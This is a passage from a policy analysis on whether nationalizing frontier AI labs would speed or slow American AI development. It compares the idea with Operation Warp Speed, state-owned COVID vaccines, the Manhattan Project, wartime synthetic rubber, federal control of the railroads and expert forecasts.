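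The companies welcome some of this control. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and OpenAI accepted the limited release partly to help build "a repeatable process for future model releases" (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). In June, they complained mostly about unclear rules.

On the evidence so far, a company in a Warp Speed for AI would probably keep control of its research, prices and staff, but share control of its release dates and customer list with the government. The government asked less of Pfizer, which sold its vaccine to any country it liked. A program could promise in its contracts not to interfere further, but the promise would bind the government only as a customer, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, court review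 and perhaps a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model. Rules like these would protect companies with or without a contract.

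## Whether state ownership would speed up AI more

By late 2026 the American government could delay an AI model or choose its first customers without owning a share in the company that made it. As owner, it could also merge rival labs or move their researchers to a guarded site. The case for the Warp Speed model over nationalization depends on such powers slowing AI development more than they speed it up. Nobody can test that directly, because no government has taken over a frontier AI company. The evidence comes from people who know the labs and from other industries that governments ran or took over in an emergency.

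### The case for a single owner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some kind of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, described in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location, and the project uses every chip it can find. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) works out how such a project might run. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists.

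A single owner could save time by ending duplicate work. Several companies now work on the same problems and hide their results from each other, so the country pays for many discoveries more than once. The owner could share each result with all its researchers and move people and chips to the most promising approach without a bidding war.

Secrecy could save time if it prevented sabotage. Harris and Harris believe China's government has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They warn that it could wait until a company is close to superintelligence, then steal the model and sabotage the training run. But they mainly want a lead over China rather than faster AI. They want the United States to slow China down and secure the labs before pushing research forward. Tighter security would probably slow American research at first.

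A state-owned lab would not need to please investors, but it would need money from Congress every year. Harris and Harris point out that the biggest data center builders expected to spend $300 billion in 2025, almost 20 percent of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. Four companies plan to spend $740 billion in 2026, which would be nearly half of that budget. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for the whole project, so they would let private investors keep funding AI capabilities and earn a return, while public money would cover security, control and oversight.

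A state that owned an AI project could also give it first claim on scarce national resources. The Manhattan Project had the government's highest priority rating for materials, AAA. But private companies can get priority ratings too, as vaccine companies did in 2020.

Neither proposal ends in full state ownership. Aschenbrenner says the project doesn't have to be literal nationalization and compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Harris and Harris recommend a public-private partnership, probably with the Department of Energy in charge. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some in government, didn't think the government would run the project well day to day.

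### How much time pooled chips could save

The strongest numerical evidence for a single project concerns computing power. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what a government project could do if it combined private companies' chips and spent $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as NASA at the peak of Apollo. By the end of 2027, it could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4, roughly two years earlier than the trend implies. They thought electricity would not be the main obstacle, because the project would need 7.4 gigawatts and companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

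Private companies have since supplied more money than the scenario assumed. The four largest data center builders plan to spend about three times the scenario's $244 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI. The remaining benefit of state ownership would be pooling the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as many chips, and that this alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

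A year's gain in the size of training runs is less than a year's gain in ability, because better algorithms also drive progress. Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, and the computation in the largest training runs grows fourfold, the trend with which Berg and Ho compare their project. Effective computing power then grows 24-fold a year, and a one-time increase of 4.5-fold is worth:

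12 × log(4.5) ÷ log(24) ≈ 5.7 months

The estimated gain rises to about seven months if algorithms improve only threefold a year. More chips would also let researchers test more ideas, which would make the gain larger. But the gain could be smaller for two reasons. Berg and Ho point out that companies run trial versions before a very large training run, and those take time however many chips are available. Many of the pooled chips are also already serving customers, and the project would have to cut those customers off to use them.

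Companies could pool chips without state ownership. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protects the participants from antitrust suits. But companies whose survival depends on beating each other have little reason to volunteer, so forced pooling may be the main thing state ownership adds.

### Advocates who want control

Many people who favor nationalization don't claim it would speed up AI. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), for example, calls nationalization a "sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensation.

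Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into national labs under democratic control, for public benefit, if they fail financially. A takeover would be least likely to slow AI down in that case, because a bankrupt lab would be losing staff and chips anyway.

A state owner could also choose to go slowly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a government project with risk thresholds that would halt development and a board that could refuse permission to train a new model. A government that nationalized AI for safety would presumably want similar controls.

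### How a takeover could slow a lab

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, gives the most detailed account of what could go wrong, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab. In this thought experiment, the government first forces a lab to change how its model behaves. Employees stop working late and start writing documents to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four essential researchers leave within a month. The lab reorganizes, and their replacements have to learn fragile systems that nobody fully documented.

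Then investors lose confidence, and the government guarantees the company's loans in return for board seats and classified work. Staff with security clearances can't discuss that work with colleagues who lack them. Customers leave, taking with them the revenue and usage data that the lab needs for its next model, and the company falls behind under government control.

The story is fictional, and jhallard chose it to show how coercion might fail, but it reflects a real difference between AI labs and factories. A government that seizes a steel mill gets the furnaces, but much of an AI lab's value is in what a few hundred people know. California law lets them join a competitor the day after they quit, and many are rich enough not to need the salary. Meta hired top researchers from rivals with packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, when jhallard was writing in early 2026, still had not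 caught up with the leading American labs.

Government pay would make it harder to keep the lab's staff. Most federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000 a year. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that governments can't match private salaries and have a poor record with advanced software projects. The government could avoid its own pay scale by hiring a contractor to run the lab, as it does at most national laboratories. That would solve part of the salary problem, but the clearances and procurement rules would remain.

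Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute analysis, is more worried about the loss of competition. In a market, rival companies try different methods, and customers' choices show which ones work. Under state ownership, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. A single project could still run competing teams, but its leader could shut a team down, which no company can do to a rival.

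Thierer makes the same objection to partial stakes, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, predicts that government seats on company boards would halt progress. That prediction seems exaggerated for a small stake like the government's in Intel.

Chinese policy offers some indirect evidence. China's government could take over its AI labs more easily than Washington could take over American ones, yet it mostly steers them through rules, contracts and access to chips. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* attributes this partly to the fear that a nationalized lab would lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. Beijing may also see less need for ownership because it can already get much of what it wants without it.

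Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, finds the net effect on American speed unclear because bureaucracy and lost innovation could offset the gain from pooling chips. It adds that a single Western project might prompt China to centralize too, or to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

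### State-made vaccines

COVID-19 allows a more direct comparison, because state-owned and private developers worked on the same problem at the same time.

| Vaccine | Owner | Large trials began | First approval at home | Efficacy in large trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | Private | July 2020 | 11 December 2020 | 95% |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Private company, university research | May 2020 | 30 December 2020 | About 70% at first |
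| Sputnik V | Russian state | September 2020 | 11 August 2020 | 91.6% |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | Chinese state | July 2020 | 30 December 2020 | 78% |
| Sinovac | Private (China) | July 2020 | 5 February 2021 | 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey |

The approval dates for the two Chinese vaccines are for general use. China had been giving both to selected groups under emergency rules since the summer of 2020.

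Russia's state-run Gamaleya institute was behind Pfizer in testing whether its vaccine prevented illness, although it appears to have won the vaccine race by four months. The Russian health ministry approved Sputnik V after trials in only 76 people, and researchers published those results three weeks after the approval, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies*. *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs* reports that the phase 3 trial started on 7 September, which was six weeks after Pfizer's.

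The vaccine worked well. In phase 3, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people fell ill, compared with 62 of 4,902 on placebo, according to *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. That efficacy was higher than AstraZeneca first reported for a vaccine of the same general type. But *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes concerns about apparently duplicated data in an early paper, and *Next-Generation Adenoviral Vector-Based Vaccines for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus-2* notes that the animal safety studies never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

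State ownership mattered mostly because the same Russian ministry helped sponsor the vaccine and decided whether to authorize it. Even so, the United States could have authorized Pfizer's vaccine on equally thin evidence in August 2020 without owning Pfizer. The shortcut also seems to have lost Russia some public trust. At the start of July 2021, fewer than one in five Russians had received a first dose, compared with more than half of Americans. Russia also had trouble producing the vaccine, whose second injection used a different virus from the first. It fell so far behind on exports that Argentina gave some people another company's vaccine as their second dose.

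The Chinese vaccines are a cleaner test, since state-owned Sinopharm and private Sinovac worked in the same country and both used killed virus, an old method. Both started large trials abroad in July 2020, and each made more than a billion doses in 2021. Sinopharm won general approval five weeks earlier. Its vaccine's efficacy fell between Sinovac's two results, which came from trials in different populations. Sinovac also had plenty of government help, so the comparison shows only that state ownership added little beyond that help.

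None of these cases involved a takeover. Gamaleya and Sinopharm had belonged to the state for decades, and their scientists had chosen to work there. The cases show roughly how an established state developer performs. The state developers did respectably but were no faster than the best private companies.

### Wartime plants that companies ran

The Manhattan Project is the favorite precedent for a national AI project. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. The Army took charge of the original project in 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945. The government owned the huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State, but companies such as DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran them. DuPont took a fee of one dollar beyond its costs. The University of California managed the Los Alamos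 laboratory.

State ownership made sense for the atomic bomb because the bomb had only one possible customer. No company would have built a plutonium factory in the hope of finding a buyer, so the government had to pay for everything whether it owned the plants or not. It also needed to control the land and keep the work secret. Frontier AI has millions of paying customers, and companies already build the data centers at their own risk.

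The project also shows that a government can be slow to commit. Aschenbrenner, who supports the analogy, recounts that Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi's early research got only $6,000, after months of waiting. The physicist Leo Szilard thought the government's slowness had delayed the work by at least a year. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

Secrecy also slowed work inside the project. Richard Feynman, who supervised a group of technicians doing calculations at Los Alamos, recalled that they solved three problems in nine months without being told what the work was for. After security officials allowed an explanation, they solved nine in three months. Experience may explain part of the speedup, but AI researchers who were told only about their own part of a project could lose time in the same way.

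Synthetic rubber is perhaps a better example for production. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber. The government spent about $700 million on some 50 plants and hired rubber, oil and chemical companies to run them. Standard Oil and the four big tire makers had agreed in December 1941 to share their patents and know-how. American output rose from about 9,000 tons in 1941 to about 920,000 in 1945.

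In the wartime synthetic rubber program, the US government took the risk that natural rubber would return after the war and make the plants worthless. Operation Warp Speed took a similar risk on vaccine factories without owning the companies or most of the plants. The rubber program succeeded at scaling up a material that German chemists had developed before the war, so it is a better model for building the chip plants and power lines that AI companies need than for speeding up their research. Goodrich made the first synthetic copy of natural rubber's molecule outside the shared program, before the government sold the plants to private companies in 1955.

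### The railroads under federal control

In both wartime programs the state mostly built something new, but on 28 December 1917 it took over a large working industry, when President Wilson put the railroads under federal control. Freight trains had jammed the eastern ports, and the railroads were short of cars. The companies had set up a board to coordinate voluntarily, but each wanted to keep profitable traffic on its own tracks, and antitrust law discouraged them from sharing it.

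The new managers sent freight by the shortest route, whichever company owned the track, and shared cars and terminals. The congestion cleared during 1918, partly because an unusually harsh winter ended. But the railroads carried only slightly more freight in 1918 than in 1917, so the government moved urgent goods sooner without adding much capacity. Federal control had cost the Treasury more than $1 billion by the time the companies got their railroads back on 1 March 1920.

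Shareholders still owned the railroads while the government controlled them, and they received a guaranteed rent. Government control helped because it could make rival railroads share. This worked within months because railroad workers mostly stayed in their jobs, at higher wages, and the trains kept running on the same tracks. It is the best historical support for forcing AI companies to pool their chips, and it shows that a government can do so through temporary control.

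During the Second World War the government left the railroads in private hands, apart from a few weeks during a labor dispute, and coordinated them from outside. The railroads carried nearly twice as much freight in 1944 as in 1940. They had spare capacity left over from the Depression, so the comparison with the First World War, when the government ran them, isn't a fair one, but private owners clearly could manage a wartime surge.

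A takeover can also fail in court. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful eight weeks later. An AI company that challenged a takeover in court could lose as much time to uncertainty even if it won.

### What forecasters expect

In *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked their panel of 11 forecasters and policy experts how likely such a project is. In a three-hour online meeting, the panelists made private forecasts, saw each other's forecasts and reasons, looked at data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and forecast again.

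They had to assume that someone in the United States will build AIR-10, a system that makes AI research ten times as fast, by the end of 2035, and estimate the probability that a government-led project would build it first. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop development and acquires the finished model. Regulating a company or buying its model later doesn't count.

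The panelists' average answer was 34 percent. Their ranges averaged 11 to 61 percent, so most of them were very unsure. The professional forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. The table breaks down the 34 percent by type of project.

| Type of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs | 14% |
| One private lab volunteers for a contract | 9% |
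| A government lab does all the work | 4% |
| The government moves a private lab's unfinished project to a government lab | 4% |
| The government legally compels one private lab to build the system | 3% |

The 3 percent covers only the case in which the government forces a lab to take the job and that lab then builds AIR-10 first, not every case in which officials might compel an AI company to do something. If a company signed willingly and officials later used the Defense Production Act to make it hurry, the panel counted that as a contract.

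Only 8 of the 34 points clearly involve a state-owned lab, although a group of labs could include one. A company nationalized before the final project began would count as a government lab. The panelists expected officials to avoid coercion and to want talent from several companies. Four said government labs were too far behind in chips and especially staff. The Department of Energy has since started the Genesis Mission, an AI platform for science built around its 17 national laboratories. Hamiltonian Journal notes that the mission has no mechanism for using private companies' ability to scale up.

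The figures also combine two questions, whether the government will start a project and whether that project will get there first. A high number could reflect a political decision to take over the leading developer, so it would not show that government is faster. The panel thought that if AIR-10 came within a few years, the government would almost certainly have to rely on private talent, through a contract or a group of labs, because it would have no time to build its own team.

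The discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The estimate from historical data was higher than the panel's, at 59 percent if every type of past innovation counts equally, but the data included no nationalizations.

### The first year and the years after

A takeover could slow a lab at first and speed it up later, so its value depends on how much time is left. Suppose it halves a lab's pace for a year, while staff leave and everyone else gets clearances, and then makes the lab 25 percent faster than before. (Both numbers are invented, and the second is generous to the government.) If the lab would have reached a goal in N months on its own, it now takes:

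12 + (N – 6) ÷ 1.25 months

| Time to the goal without a takeover | Time with a takeover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16.8 months | 4.8 months later |
| 2 years | 26.4 months | 2.4 months later |
| 3 years | 36 months | No difference |
| 5 years | 55.2 months | 4.8 months earlier |

Pooling chips would improve these results. If the pooled chips arrived at the end of the first year and were worth the full 5.7 months of progress, the takeover would almost break even on a one-year goal and come out about two months ahead on a two-year goal. The case for ownership over short periods therefore depends almost entirely on pooling. Private labs that shared chips under a temporary order, as the railroads shared cars, might get most of the benefit and lose much less than six months at the start. Their researchers would keep their employers, salaries and stock, though some might still leave in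 protest.

The disruption could also last longer than a year. Harris and Harris want a new data center with security designed in from the start, and they say essential infrastructure takes years to build. If AIR-10 is a year or two away, a project that waited for the secure site would probably start after the private labs had reached it.

When officials and experts have rehearsed a short deadline, many have chosen measures that don't need state ownership. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants were told that China had begun a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months. Across six runs, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and they saw a chance to give labs access to sensitive or classified government data, which private money can't buy. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would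 gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

Short timelines also favor state ownership in one way. The main drawback of a takeover is losing people, and AI is taking over more of their work. jhallard expects a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers to break under pressure, but thinks one with 15 executives and mostly automated research would look more like a defense contractor, which the government knows how to manage. Nobody knows how soon research will be that automated, or whether the last few dozen researchers will ever be replaceable.

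Taking over a lab now could drive away the people who make it fast, so a government that cared only about speed would have a reason to wait. Once AI can do their jobs, losing them would slow the lab less, but the lab would also need less government help to speed up.
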